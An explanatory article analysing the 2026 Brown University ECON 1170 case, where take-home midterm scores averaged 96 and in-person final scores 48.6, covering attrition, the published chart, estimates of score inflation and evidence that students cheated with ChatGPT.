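# Take-home and in-person exam scores in Roberto Serrano's economics course at Brown University, 2026

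## How did the two exams come to be held under different conditions?

In the spring of 2026, Roberto Serrano gave the students in an advanced undergraduate economics course at Brown University a take-home midterm. They averaged 96 out of 100. In May, the remaining students took the final exam in person, under supervision, and averaged 48.6. On 8 July, the trade publication Inside Higher Ed published a chart of both scores for each of the 59 students who took the final, using data that Serrano supplied, and many people shared it as evidence that students cheat with AI.

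The average scores on the two exams differ by 47.4 percentage points. Some of that gap may be score inflation, meaning points that the same students would not have earned under supervision. But the time limit, the questions and the group of students taking the exam also changed between March and May. Serrano made the midterm a take-home exam in response to a shooting, then held the final in person in response to the midterm, so he did not plan the two exams as a comparison.

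### The course and the shooting

Serrano, a native of Madrid, has taught at Brown for 34 years. His field is game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. His work includes two widely used textbooks and an editorship at the field's leading journal, according to Gioino (2026) in the Fortune article *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*. He has been blind since he was 17. During his classes, an assistant writes on the whiteboard and handles the slides, and he does the rest of the teaching himself, according to Pascual (2026) in *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University*, published in the Spanish newspaper El País.

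The course is ECON 1170, Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory. Welfare economics studies when markets leave people as well off as their resources allow. Social choice theory studies ways of turning many people's preferences into a single decision, such as voting. Students write mathematical proofs about both, and in past years they did so in weekly problem sets, a midterm and a final. Serrano has taught the course for nearly two decades, and the midterm was always held in person until 2026.

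On 13 December 2025, a former PhD student opened fire in a Brown classroom during a review session for an introductory economics course, killing two people and wounding nine. One of the dead, Ella Cook, had come to Serrano's office that week to ask him to be her adviser. Two of the wounded were his students. Both were in danger for weeks but survived.

The spring semester began just over a month later. Many students still felt anxious on campus, and Serrano told Pascual that he chose take-home exams "to make life a little easier for students". He had never given one before in his 34 years at Brown.

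Accounts differ on whether Serrano planned one take-home exam or two. Pascual reports that he planned both the midterm and the final as take-home exams. Svrluga (2026) reports the same in the Washington Post article *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight*, and adds that the syllabus made this clear. Whitford (2026) also suggests this in *Brown Professor Suspects Most of His Class Used AI to Cheat*, the Inside Higher Ed article that carried the chart, by referring to "promised take-home exams" and describing the in-person final as a change of plan. The student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald, covered the story first, in April. Its article, *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path*, mentions the take-home format only for "the first midterm", and Gioino also mentions only a midterm.

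The April article, which is closest to the events, does not contradict the later ones. By then Serrano had decided to return to in-person exams in all his courses, so a reporter had little reason to mention an abandoned plan for the final. Most likely, both exams were planned as take-homes when the students enrolled.

The course enrolled 86 students in 2026. Earlier editions had drawn at most 30, and in one semester as few as 8, Serrano told the news site GoLocalProv in an interview quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Brown University Prof Alleges Widespread Cheating With Help From AI* (2026). Whitford writes that Serrano attributes the increase to the take-home exams, while in Svrluga's account he only wonders whether they were the reason. His guess is plausible, since the new format was the obvious change in the course that year, though timetables and word of mouth can also raise enrolment.

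If the guess is right, it is harder to use past averages, the natural baseline, to estimate how this class would have scored under normal conditions. ECON 1170 used to attract a few very good students. A class nearly three times as large as the previous maximum probably included many who would not have taken the course in another year, and some of them may have been weaker at proofs.

### The rules and questions of the midterm

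Students do a take-home exam away from the classroom, with nobody watching. Many such exams let students consult whatever they like, but Serrano's was closed-book, which means that notes, books and other aids were forbidden. Whether students followed that rule depended only on their honesty. They signed an academic integrity pledge when they took the test, Svrluga reports.

Trust of this kind has a history in the Ivy League, the group of eight old private universities in the northeastern United States that includes Brown. At Princeton, another member, teachers had left the room during exams since 1893. Students pledged not to cheat and were expected to report anyone who did. In May 2026, the Princeton faculty voted to bring in supervisors. Even the old system had some protection that Serrano's take-home midterm lacked, because Princeton students worked in the same room and could see one another.

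Serrano also saw an academic advantage in the format. Students had practically unlimited time, so he could make the questions harder than usual and, as he told Pascual, "see how far they can go". He took models the class had studied and altered some of their assumptions. Students then had to work out which of several claims still held, and prove their answers.

A textbook theorem can illustrate why this is hard, though it is not one of Serrano's own questions. Under the first welfare theorem, trade at market prices in the standard model of competitive markets leads to an efficient result, meaning that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The proof assumes that, whatever bundle of goods a person holds, that person would prefer some slightly different bundle. Suppose an exam drops that assumption and asks whether the theorem still holds. It does not, because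 a person who is indifferent to all goods may keep things that a neighbour wants, and handing them over would help the neighbour without making the owner worse off. A student who had memorised the theorem would be inclined to answer "true". To answer "false" and justify it, the student has to see which step of the proof used the missing assumption or construct a counterexample.

Notes would help only a little with a question like that. Time helps more, because a student can try a proof, find the gap in it and start again. The unlimited time therefore offset some of the added difficulty, though it is hard to say how much. Serrano thought that he had written a harder exam than in previous years and that scores should have been lower as a result.

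### The results of 5 March

The class took the midterm on 5 March. The mean score was 96 and the median was 98. Of the 86 students, 40 scored a perfect 100. The other 46 must therefore have averaged about 92.5, so few can have done poorly.

Pascual writes at one point that 89 students took the midterm. This appears to be an error, because 86 students were enrolled according to the same article, and its figures for the final, 59 present and 27 absent, also add up to 86.

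Serrano told several reporters that the midterm average had ranged from 65 to 80 in previous years, although The Brown Daily Herald quotes him as putting the top of the range at 85. Either way, the new average was at least 11 points higher than any he remembered, on an exam he considered harder. *Brown University professor bans take-home exams after mass cheating* (The College Fix, 2026) quotes him from an interview with the Chronicle of Higher Education as saying, "I immediately knew that something was fishy."

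The scores also could not separate the best students from the merely good, because 40 people shared the top mark. Statisticians call this loss of information a ceiling effect. It would have been a nuisance even in an honest class, and here it meant that Serrano could not tell from the marks which students had earned their 100. His graders ran the questions through ChatGPT and found that some of its answers resembled the students' answers, which strengthened his suspicion.

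### Serrano's offer to the class

In a message to the class, Serrano said that he suspected many of them of having used AI to cheat, and that the final would now take place in person, with his dean's approval. Instead of cancelling the midterm at once, he offered the students "a chance to prove me wrong". The midterm would count if the distribution of scores on the final was roughly similar to the distribution on the midterm. Otherwise he would void the midterm and increase the weight of the final, which he said he expected to do.

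Serrano also raised the matter in class. Gioino reports that Serrano asked the students why they were at a university if they refused to learn, and reminded them that they had all signed the honor code. No one answered. Serrano thought most of those who had cheated were absent.

According to Pascual, the final already counted for 50 percent of the course grade. Weekly exercises apparently counted too, since Serrano has said that they will stop counting from the next academic year. If both details are correct, the midterm was worth less than half of the grade, and that share was now in doubt.

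The offer applied to the whole class, so a student who took the midterm honestly and did equally well on the final would still lose the midterm score if enough classmates did much worse. The message did not define "roughly similar." The exams also differed in ways unrelated to cheating. The final lasted three hours, according to Svrluga, whereas the midterm had practically no time limit. Some decline would have been unsurprising even in an honest class, particularly because the midterm average of 96 left little room for improvement. The comparison was a reasonable way to detect a very large difference, but would have been unreliable for a small one.

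### Who was left by May

The announcement also gave students who had not learned the material a reason to drop the course, since they now faced a supervised exam that would probably decide most of their grade. Serrano told the Chronicle that students dropped out steadily between March and May.

According to Whitford, 18 of the 86 students dropped the course after Serrano's message and another 9 stayed enrolled but did not take the final, which left 59. Gioino and Svrluga both write that 27 students dropped the course, but they seem to have combined the two groups. Either way, 31 percent of the class did not take the final.

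Of the 27 students who left or stayed away, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. That is more than half of the 40 students with perfect scores. Only 5 of the other 46 students, about one in nine, left or stayed away. In an ordinary course, one would expect the students who did badly on the midterm to be the most likely to give up.

One obvious innocent reason to avoid the in-person final was fear of sitting in a classroom, which some students had and which was why Serrano had offered take-home exams. But it is hard to see why that fear would be so concentrated among students with perfect scores. A better innocent explanation is that they had the most to lose. A student who had honestly earned 100 was about to see it cancelled, and might have preferred to drop the course rather than stake the grade on one exam. That may explain some of the departures, but it is unlikely to explain all 22, because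 a student who could solve Serrano's harder questions unaided had less reason than most to fear the final.

Because some students did not take the final, the two exam averages describe different groups. The midterm average of 96 covers 86 students, and the final average of 48.6 covers 59. Only 18 of the 40 students with perfect midterm scores took the final in May.

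## What does the chart show, and who made it?

Serrano supplied the scores, and Inside Higher Ed made the chart and published it with Datawrapper, an online charting tool. FlowingData, a website about data visualisation, credits the chart to Whitford, who wrote the article it appeared in. TechSpot's headline, *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams*, suggests instead that Serrano made it.

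Serrano compiled the scores before he went public with the story in late June. In May he sent the same data to Brown's Academic Code Committee, the elected, faculty-led body that judges alleged cheating, according to a passage of Whitford's article quoted in the Why Evolution Is True post *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026).

Both sets of marks therefore come from the person who made the accusation, and he had told the class in advance that he expected the final to look different from the midterm. Markers who expect poor work may give less partial credit, and proofs leave plenty of room for that. Still, this is unlikely to explain much of a 47-point gap. Brown's spokesperson, Brian Clark, responded to Whitford with a statement about procedure. He did not dispute the scores in the passage that Why Evolution Is True quotes.

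### How to read it

The chart has one row for each of the 59 students who took the final, with numbers in place of names. An orange dot marks the student's midterm score and a gray dot marks the final. Serrano's offer to the class concerned only the overall distributions of the scores, which he could have compared without knowing who earned what. The chart pairs each student's two scores, so a reader can also see whether the same students did well on both exams.

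According to the caption in The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, nearly all the midterm scores, shown as orange dots, lie between 85 and 100. The gray dots range from 0 to 95. Aftermath's *How AI Is Ruining Education, In One Handy Chart* lists five students' scores, and The Decoder gives the last three of these.

| Student | Midterm | Final | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5 | 95 | −0.5 |
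| 22 | 55 | 59 | +4 |
| 41 | 94.5 | 37 | −57.5 |
| 52 | 100 | 19 | −81 |
| 54 | 100 | 16.5 | −83.5 |
| 57, 58 and 59 | 100 | 0 | −100 |

The students are almost certainly numbered from the highest final score to the lowest. Among these eight, students with higher numbers always have equal or lower final scores. The only three students who scored zero are Students 57, 58 and 59, which would happen about once in 32,500 times if the numbering were random. Numbering by the size of the drop would not fit, because Student 22, who improved, would then come first.

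Aftermath reports that Serrano passed anyone with at least 40 and that 19 students failed. That number also fits, since there are 19 students from Student 41, who scored 37, to Student 59.

When the rows are sorted from the best final to the worst, the widest gaps between the dots tend to be at the bottom, even in an honest class. But in an honest class the orange scores would probably also fall along with the gray ones, since students who do badly on one exam usually do worse than average on another. In this chart, the last three rows all have an orange dot at 100.

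### The results of the final

The mean on the final was 48.6. Serrano told Whitford that it had never been below 65 before. The three zeros lowered the mean only a little, since the other 56 students averaged 51.2. If the numbering follows the final scores, the middle student, number 30, scored between 37 and 59.

Very few students did about equally well on both exams. Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person* counts two whose final score was within 10 percent of their midterm score, one of whom did better on the final. These must be Students 1 and 22. Since midterm scores cannot exceed 100, a final within 10 percent of the midterm is also within 10 points. A gap of less than 10 points can still be more than 10 percent (a fall from 60 to 52 is 8 points but 13 percent), but few midterm scores were low enough for this to matter.

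The same count implies that nobody except Student 1 scored above 90 on the final, because anyone else who did would also have been within 10 percent of their midterm score.

Jacobs writes in *Quick, easy, worthless* that Serrano told Business Insider he respects the two students, whom Jacobs calls "the two non-cheaters". The scores are not enough to conclude that the other 57 cheated. An honest student could easily lose more than 10 points once there was a time limit. A student could also cheat on one exam and then do well on the next.

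Other readers of the chart were less strict. Aftermath found "a few other plausible spreads" in it. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, in a post reproduced by Why Evolution Is True, congratulated Student 31 along with Students 1 and 22. Going by the numbering, Student 31 scored between 37 and 59 on the final, so the midterm score was presumably low too.

Students 1 and 22 also show how differently the two exams ranked the class. Student 1 had the best final score but scored 95.5 on the midterm, slightly below the class average. The midterm median was 98, so at least half of the 86 students did better on that exam.

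Student 22 scored 55 on the midterm, which must have been one of the lowest scores. On the final, the student scored 59, about 10 points above the average, and ranked 22nd out of 59 students. Aftermath describes this student as "in way over their head", which would be a fair guess from the midterm alone.

At least five of the eight students with the lowest final exam scores had perfect midterms. Of the 59 students on the chart, 18 had a perfect midterm, so if the two scores were unrelated, one would expect two or three of them among the bottom eight. With so few students, the difference could be chance.

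### Did scores fall by 50 percent?

eDiscovery Today's *Scores Fell 50%* (2026) repeats a figure from an Ars Technica headline. As a relative change, it is nearly correct, since the fall of 47.4 percentage points is 49.4 percent of 96.

The fall in percent and the fall in points are similar here only because the midterm average was close to 100. If the average had been 70, which would have been normal for this course, a 50 percent fall would have been 35 points.

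The two averages also cover different groups of students, but it is possible to estimate how the 59 who took the final did on the midterm:

- The 86 midterm scores add up to about 8,256 points.
- The 27 students who did not take the final include 22 with a score of 100. If the other 5 were typical of the students without a perfect score, they averaged about 92.5. Together the 27 account for about 2,663 points.
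- That leaves about 5,593 points for the remaining 59 students, or 94.8 each.

On this estimate, the same 59 students fell from 94.8 to 48.6, a loss of 46.2 points, or 49 percent. Mixing the two groups therefore makes little difference to the headline figure. The estimate does not measure how the 27 students who did not take the final would have done on it.

Individual losses varied widely, so a typical student's score may not have halved even though the average fell by about half. Student 41 lost 61 percent of the midterm score, Students 52 and 54 lost more than 80 percent, and Student 1 lost almost nothing. For the average to be 48.6, many of the other students must have fallen between these extremes.

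### What is missing from the chart

The chart omits the 27 students who dropped the course or missed the final, most of whom had perfect midterm scores. It also omits scores from earlier years. To judge how much the midterm overstated what a student knew, it would be better to compare the orange dot with the student's score on the same exam under supervision than with the gray dot beside it, but no one knows what that score would have been.

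The chart also puts two different exams on one scale, although a 60 on a hard exam may reflect more knowledge than an 80 on an easy one. The distance between a student's two dots therefore reflects any difference in difficulty between the exams as well as any change in the student's performance.

A harder final would affect the students' ranking less than their average score. If the final were 20 points harder for everyone, every gray dot would sit 20 points lower, but the best students would still be at the top. The added difficulty alone would not put students with perfect midterms at the bottom. In practice, a harder exam does not affect everyone equally, and a switch from untimed to timed work hurts slow students most. Even so, one would expect students who did well on the first exam to do better than average on the second.

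### The correlation between the two scores

The usual way to check this for a whole class is to calculate a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line when one plots the finals against the midterms. An r of 0 means that there is no linear relationship. If m stands for a student's midterm score, f for the final, and m̄ and f̄ for the class averages, the formula is:

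r = Σ(m − m̄)(f − f̄) / √[Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(f − f̄)²]

The symbol Σ means to add up the results for all the students. A student who is above average on both exams, or below average on both, raises r, while a student who is above average on one and below average on the other lowers it. The lower half of the formula keeps r between −1 and 1.

Inside Higher Ed did not plot a correlation. Why Evolution Is True judges by eye that there is none, because many students who did terribly on the final had nearly perfect midterms. A reader commenting under the post gives r as 0.38 after leaving out two low scores and all the scores of 100. The reader does not show the calculation, and those exclusions would remove about a third of the students, so the figure is weak evidence. The eight students in the table above cannot show whether the scores are correlated either, because writers picked them for being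 striking.

Even an exact value of r would be hard to interpret because of the ceiling effect. If five students scored 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 on a first exam with no maximum score, and 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a second, the correlation would be 1. With the first exam capped at 100, the same students would score 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, and r would drop to 0.71, although they knew just as much. If all five scored 100 on the first exam, r would be undefined, because the formula would require dividing by zero.

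This example is more extreme than the real case, since only 31 percent of the students on the chart had a perfect midterm score. If the scores would otherwise have followed a bell curve, recording the top 31 percent as 100 would reduce a correlation of 0.70 only to about 0.65.

The narrow range of the other midterm scores probably matters more. Every exam score includes some luck, such as a careless slip or a generous marker. Suppose that luck typically moves a midterm score by 4 points, and that the correlation with the final would be 0.70 without it. If scores without luck would typically be 15 points from the average, luck lowers the correlation only to 0.68. If they would typically be 4 points from the average, luck lowers it to about 0.5. The Brown Daily Herald reported in April that half the class scored 98 or more, so this midterm was closer to the second case.

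A single unusual student can also change the result considerably. Student 22 was about 40 points below average on the midterm and 10 points above average on the final. Suppose that the other 58 students' scores had a correlation of 0.30, with standard deviations (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 5 points on the midterm and 25 on the final. Adding Student 22 would lower the correlation to about 0.17. The commenter apparently left Student 22 out, which is defensible, but Student 22 is one of the few students whose midterm score looks like a measure of what they knew.

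A correlation near zero would not prove cheating. If every student had copied from the same chatbot, the midterm scores would be unrelated to how much each had learned, and the correlation would be close to zero. But it could also be low in an honest class that found the midterm easy, because whether a student got 94 or 100 would then depend on small slips.

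## How far were the midterm scores inflated?

Judging by earlier midterms in ECON 1170, the 2026 average was about 24 points too high, though the past averages are consistent with anything from 11 to 31 points. If this unusually large class was also weaker than earlier ones, the inflation was greater, perhaps about 40 points. These estimates are calculations from the averages and student numbers that reporters published, and they don't depend on how the students gained the extra points.

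The 47.4-point gap between the two exams compares the midterm with a different exam rather than with the same exam under supervision, so it does not measure how far the midterm scores were inflated. Even without cheating, a class can average 75 on one exam and 65 on the next.

The gap between a student's midterm and final scores is not necessarily the amount by which the midterm score was inflated. Dr. Drang (2026), in *Plotting of and by students*, downloaded the data from Inside Higher Ed and redrew the chart with one vertical bar per student, running from the final score to the midterm score. The midterm scores work out to about 46 points higher on average. But Student 22 scored 4 points higher on the final, which is no reason to think that supervision would have raised this student's midterm score by 4 points. Similarly, a long bar does not show that a midterm score was inflated by the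 bar's full length.

Dr. Drang also noticed that the student numbers do not strictly follow the order of the final scores, although they do for the eight pairs of scores that Aftermath and The Decoder picked out. Dr. Drang presumes that the students are listed in order of course grade, which depended mostly on the final. Anything inferred from the numbering, such as Student 22's rank on the final or the range for the middle student's score, is therefore approximate. The estimates below use class averages instead.

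### Average scores in earlier years

Past midterm averages ranged from 65 to 80 according to Whitford and Gioino, or from 65 to 85 according to The Brown Daily Herald. Svrluga gives a range from the 60s to the 80s, which fits either version. The only published figure for the final is the minimum of 65.

That minimum is a poor guide to a normal year, because the typical final average must have been higher unless every class averaged exactly 65. In *AI × LEARNING*, a digest on teaching for colleagues at Duke Kunshan University in China, Yisu (2026) includes a graphic that compares the 2026 midterm with the range for a typical year, but the 2026 final with a bar labelled as the historical low.

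None of these accounts lists the averages year by year. A reasonable guess at a normal midterm average is 72.5, the midpoint of the range from 65 to 80. The normal figure would be well above that if most classes averaged about 78 and a single bad one averaged 65.

The extremes of the range may also be partly due to the small size of past classes. Suppose individual scores typically lie 20 points from the average. Chance differences in who enrols would then typically move the class average by about 7 points in a class of 8, the smallest Serrano remembers, but by only about 2 points in a class of 86. A few unusually strong or weak students could have produced an average of 65 or 85 in a small class, but not in a large one. If the 2026 students had resembled earlier ones, their average would therefore probably have been nearer the middle of the range.

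### Splitting the gap into three parts

Let M be the average on the 2026 midterm and F the average on the 2026 final. Let M0 and F0 be the baselines, meaning the averages that would have been normal on each exam. Then:

M − F = (M − M0) + (M0 − F0) + (F0 − F)

Each baseline appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both cancel out, and the equation holds whatever values one chooses for them. With M = 96, F = 48.6, M0 = 72.5 and F0 = 65, it becomes:

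47.4 = 23.5 + 7.5 + 16.4

The midterm average was 23.5 points above normal, and the final average was 16.4 points below normal. In an ordinary year, the average drops 7.5 points from midterm to final. On these figures, the high midterm accounts for half of the gap between the two averages, the low final for about a third, and the usual drop for the rest.

The split changes with the baselines, as these calculations show:

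| Normal midterm (M0) | Normal final (F0) | Midterm above normal | Normal drop | Final below normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 65 | 31 | 0 | 16.4 |
| 72.5 | 65 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 16.4 |
| 80 | 65 | 16 | 15 | 16.4 |
| 85 | 65 | 11 | 20 | 16.4 |
| 72.5 | 72.5 | 23.5 | 0 | 23.9 |

The "Midterm above normal" column gives the simplest estimate of score inflation. The estimate runs from 16 to 31 points with the range Whitford reports, and starts at 11 with the Herald's. It does not depend on the final, so doubt about the normal final average does not affect it.

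It is hard to believe that the midterm scores were inflated by only 11 points. If they were, these 86 students would have matched the best midterm average Serrano could remember had they been supervised, on an exam he had made harder than usual. If the scores were inflated by 31 points, the supervised students would have matched the worst average, which is easier to imagine for a class this large.

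These estimates look modest beside the 47-point gap partly because an exam score cannot exceed 100. A class that would normally average 72.5 can gain at most 27.5 points. The 2026 class averaged 96 on the midterm, a gain of 23.5 points, or 85 percent of the possible gain.

The baseline also needs adjusting for the exam itself. If Serrano's harder questions would have lowered a normal class's average by 5 points under the usual conditions, the baseline falls to 67.5 and the inflation rises to 28.5 points. Unlimited time has the opposite effect. If it would have raised scores by 5 points in a supervised exam, only 18.5 of the 23.5 points would count as inflation. Serrano made the questions harder because the students had unlimited time, so the two effects may partly cancel out. But he had never set a take-home exam before, so he had no earlier results to show how much difficulty the extra time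 would offset.

### Could the whole gap be inflation?

The inflation is the actual midterm average minus the average these 86 students would have earned on the same midterm under supervision. Nobody observed that second average. The estimate of 23.5 points uses the baseline of 72.5 in its place. Treating the whole gap between the midterm and final averages as inflation uses the final average, 48.6, instead.

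The most natural way to justify 48.6 is to assume that the midterm and final averages are about the same in a normal year, and that whatever lowered the final average below its baseline would have lowered a supervised midterm average by just as much.

The first assumption may be roughly true. The normal drop of 7.5 points used above is probably too large, because it comes from comparing the middle of one range with the bottom of another. If final averages were typically 70, the drop would be only 2.5 points, and if they were typically above 72.5, students normally did better on the final.

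The second assumption is more doubtful, because it depends on why the final went badly. If the students were weaker than usual at writing proofs, they would have been weaker in March too, and would have done badly on a supervised midterm. If the final was harder than in other years, or the students stopped working after March, the low final scores would be weak evidence of how they would have done on a supervised midterm.

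Economists often deal with a normal drop by using a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in the unusual case and subtract the change that would have happened anyway. Here the calculation is:

(96 − 48.6) − (72.5 − 65) = 39.9

This avoids the first assumption but keeps the second. The estimated inflation is then 39.9 points, which implies that the midterm average would have been 56.1 under supervision. If the normal final average were 70, the estimate would be 44.9 points.

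One can also suppose that only part of the final's shortfall would have appeared on a supervised midterm. Let s be that part, from 0 to 1. With the same baselines, the inflation is:

23.5 + 16.4s

If s is 0, the low final has no bearing on the midterm, and the inflation is 23.5 points. If s is one half, the inflation is 31.7 points, and if s is 1, it is again 39.9. Most of the disagreement about the inflation is therefore about how much of the weakness in May was already there in March.

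The inflation could also have exceeded the 47.4-point gap. Serrano wrote the midterm for people with unlimited time. If the same students had taken it under supervision with a three-hour limit, they might have averaged even less than the 48.6 they scored on the final.

### The students who did not take the final

Twenty-seven students dropped the course or missed the final. They included 22 of the 40 with perfect midterm scores (55 percent) and 5 of the other 46 (11 percent).

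If leaving had nothing to do with the midterm score, about 12 or 13 of the 27 would be expected to have perfect scores, and the chance of 22 or more would be about 1 in 94,000. This calculation assumes that students decided independently. Friends may well have left together, so the true chance is probably higher, but coincidence is still a poor explanation for a difference this large.

This pattern slightly lowers the midterm average of the 59 who stayed. The earlier estimate of 94.8 is based on an average of about 92.5 for the 5 leavers without perfect scores. An average of 99 for those 5 would give 94.3, and an average of 80 would give 95.9. Because the published average of 96 is rounded, the estimate could be off by up to another 0.7 points.

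The commenter on Why Evolution Is True who calculated a correlation also gave an average of about 72 for the two exams combined, which fits this estimate. If that average covers all 59 students, their midterm average was about 95.4, since 95.4 and 48.6 average 72.

Attrition matters more for the final, because nobody knows how the 27 missing students would have done, though their possible scores have limits. The 59 final scores add up to about 2,867 points, and the table shows what the average for all 86 students would have been under different assumptions about the missing scores.

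| Assumed average of the missing 27 | Calculated final average for all 86 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 |
| 30 | 42.8 |
| 48.6 | 48.6 |
| 65 | 53.7 |
| 100 | 64.7 |

The departure of good students does not fully explain the poor result in May. Even if all 27 students who left had earned a perfect score, the average would have been 64.7, just below the previous minimum of 65.

Under the same limits, the gap for all 86 students would have been between 31.3 and 62.7 points. Both ends are unrealistic, but the range shows how much the 47.4-point figure depends on who turned up.

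In his post about the chart, Brendan Nyhan wrote that "the reality is even worse" because 27 students had already left. He is probably right that the average would have been lower than the published 48.6 if they had taken the exam, since students who expected to fail had the most reason to avoid it. But if many of the 27 were capable students protecting a good record, they could have raised the average.

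It is less clear that the missing students should count in comparisons with earlier years. Past final averages presumably also covered only students who took the exam, and in most courses some struggling students drop out before the end. In that sense, the 59 students who took the final are the right group to compare with the old minimum of 65. But 31 percent of this class was missing, and Serrano has not said how many students usually left.

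The estimate of 23.5 points avoids most of these problems because it compares a midterm that all 86 students took with earlier midterms, which also came before any late departures. Attrition affects only the estimates that use scores on the final to measure how strong the class was. If the missing students would have done worse than their classmates, those estimates are too low.

### The effect of a larger class

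Pascual describes the course's usual students as few but very good. If the 86 who enrolled in 2026 were a less select group, the past averages are too high a baseline for both the midterm and the final.

A weaker class would make the low final less surprising, because it would explain some of the 16.4 points below the baseline. But it would make the high midterm more surprising. Even the small classes of very good students had lost an average of 20 to 35 points on the midterm (or 15 to 35, by the Herald's range), and a weaker class should have lost more.

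Suppose that 30 of the 59 students who took the final were typical ECON 1170 students and averaged 65, the lowest average in earlier years. The other 29 would then have averaged about 32, given the overall average of 48.6. That is well below the 40 points that Serrano required for a pass, but it is possible, since three students scored 0 and at least two others scored below 20. A mix of typical students and much weaker newcomers could therefore explain the final average, even if the typical students did no worse than in a bad year.

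The published averages do not show that the class divided this way. Svrluga reports that Serrano was pleased to find "a very strong group of students" in the final, which fits the idea of a capable core, but she does not say how large the group was. Some newcomers may have been excellent, and some students of the kind who usually took the course may have done badly.

A similar calculation applies such a mixture to the midterm. Suppose that 30 of the 86 students would have earned the normal average of 72.5 under supervision. The table uses several possible averages for the other 56.

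| Supervised average of the other 56 | Supervised average of all 86 (M*) | Calculated inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 72.5 | 72.5 | 23.5 |
| 60 | 64.4 | 31.6 |
| 50 | 57.8 | 38.2 |
| 40 | 51.3 | 44.7 |

If the newcomers were as strong as earlier students, the estimate stays at 23.5 points. If they would have averaged 50 on a supervised midterm, it rises to 38.2, close to the 39.9 points that difference-in-differences gives. These two results are not independent evidence, because the low final exam scores are also the main reason to suspect that the newcomers were weak. The estimate would reach the full 47.4 points only if the 56 newcomers would have averaged about 36.

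On these figures, the midterm scores were most plausibly inflated by about 24 to 40 points. The inflation would be about 24 points if the class was as good as earlier ones, but it was probably weaker, since enrolment had nearly tripled and the final average fell to a record low. An estimate of 40 points is probably too high, because it requires the students to have been as far behind earlier classes in March as they were in May, after two more months to fall behind.

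The inflation also probably differed between students. A student who would have scored 95 under supervision could gain at most 5 points, while one who would have scored 40 could gain 60. In the example where the newcomers would have averaged 50, the 30 usual students could have gained at most 27.5 points on average, and the 56 newcomers at most 50 points. Most of the extra points would then have gone to the students who knew the least, and a midterm that normally separated strong students from weak ones would have given nearly all of them scores within a few points of each other.

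## Was AI the cause of the gap?

AI was probably the main reason the midterm scores were so high. The evidence for this is largely one odd proof that ChatGPT produced and many students handed in, and it is weaker than the evidence that students broke the rules. Students took the final under supervision, so AI could have lowered those scores only indirectly, by keeping students from learning the material or by leading weaker students to enroll because they expected to use it on take-home exams.

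### The contrived proof

Serrano and his graders ran the midterm questions through ChatGPT and compared its answers with the students'. He told Whitford that the chatbot's answers were "kind of correct, but very off and with a very convoluted style". One question had a simple direct proof, but ChatGPT gave a proof by contradiction that Serrano called "very contrived". Gioino reports that the same argument appeared in dozens of students' exams.

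A direct proof starts from what is given and works towards the conclusion. A proof by contradiction supposes that the conclusion is false and shows that something impossible would follow. As an illustration (this is not a question from the exam), here are two proofs that the sum of two even numbers is even:

- **Direct:** An even number is twice a whole number, so call the two numbers 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number.
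- **By contradiction:** Suppose the sum is odd. Then 2a + 2b = 2c + 1 for some whole number c, so a + b − c = ½. But adding and subtracting whole numbers always gives a whole number, so the sum cannot be odd.

Both proofs are valid and would earn full marks, but the second is needlessly indirect. A teacher who found the same indirect argument in dozens of exams would wonder where the students got it.

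A proof by contradiction would not be very suspicious on its own. The usual textbook proof of the first welfare theorem is by contradiction, so students might try the same approach where they don't need it. It is harder to explain why dozens of them would independently choose the same contrived steps. The news reports describe the proof only in general terms, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the students' versions matched ChatGPT's.

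The strength of this evidence depends on how often students would write such a proof without ChatGPT. Suppose there is an even chance that a particular student used it. If 60 percent of users and only 5 percent of other students would write this proof, finding it raises the probability that the student used ChatGPT from 50 to 92 percent. If 30 percent of other students would write it, the probability rises only to 67 percent.

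The graders could estimate the first percentage by asking ChatGPT the question many times, since its answers vary. Exams from before students had chatbots would help them estimate the second. No one has reported trying either method.

Even a perfect match would not prove that every student with the proof had used ChatGPT, because one student could have asked it and passed the answer to friends.

### Serrano's wider argument

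Serrano also bases his case on the scores and on how many students with perfect midterms left before the final. He told Svrluga it was "basically impossible" to find an explanation for the data "beyond massive cheating".

That claim covers cheating by any method. Marginal Revolution's *AI cheating on math econ at Brown* (2026) reprints a passage in which Pascual likewise writes that Serrano has conclusive evidence that at least 50 students cheated. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cheating Scandal Uncovered at Brown University* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, changes this to "at least 50 students used ChatGPT".

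None of these accounts explains how Serrano arrived at 50, which is 58 percent of the class. Since 40 students had perfect scores, at least 10 of the 50 must have scored less than 100.

Judging by the midterm scores, more than 50 students may have cheated. If exactly 50 did, the other 36 must have averaged about 90 or more, even if the cheaters had the 50 highest scores. That is at least 5 points above the best class average Serrano remembered, and this exam was harder. On the final, only one student scored above 90. If 50 or fewer students cheated, unlimited time must have helped the honest students a great deal.

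In *No! You're saying students cheat?*, the biologist PZ Myers criticises Serrano's offer to count the midterm if the final scores were similar. Myers calls it a "phony deal" because, in his view, Serrano should have known the scores would not be close. Myers does not dispute the cheating, and his objection applies more to a modest drop than to one this large.

### Other explanations for the high midterm scores

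Some students may have used forbidden notes or books, which could explain a modest rise in scores, particularly among those who understood the material but had forgotten a definition or a theorem. Notes and books do not easily explain 40 perfect scores, because students could not simply copy the answers to Serrano's altered models from them. SciTechDaily's *Defying expectations researchers find little evidence of cheating with online unsupervised exams* reports two researchers' similar view that students who don't understand the content may struggle to find the right answer even with Google. A book could explain the contrived proof only if it contained that proof, in which case ChatGPT and the students might both have got it from there.

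Collaboration is a more serious possibility. Serrano told The Brown Daily Herald that students who often study together had handed in "absolutely identical" exams and lost points on the same questions. ChatGPT usually words its answers differently each time, so if the exams matched word for word, the students probably copied from one another or shared a single chatbot answer. The Herald did not report whether the wording matched or only the arguments.

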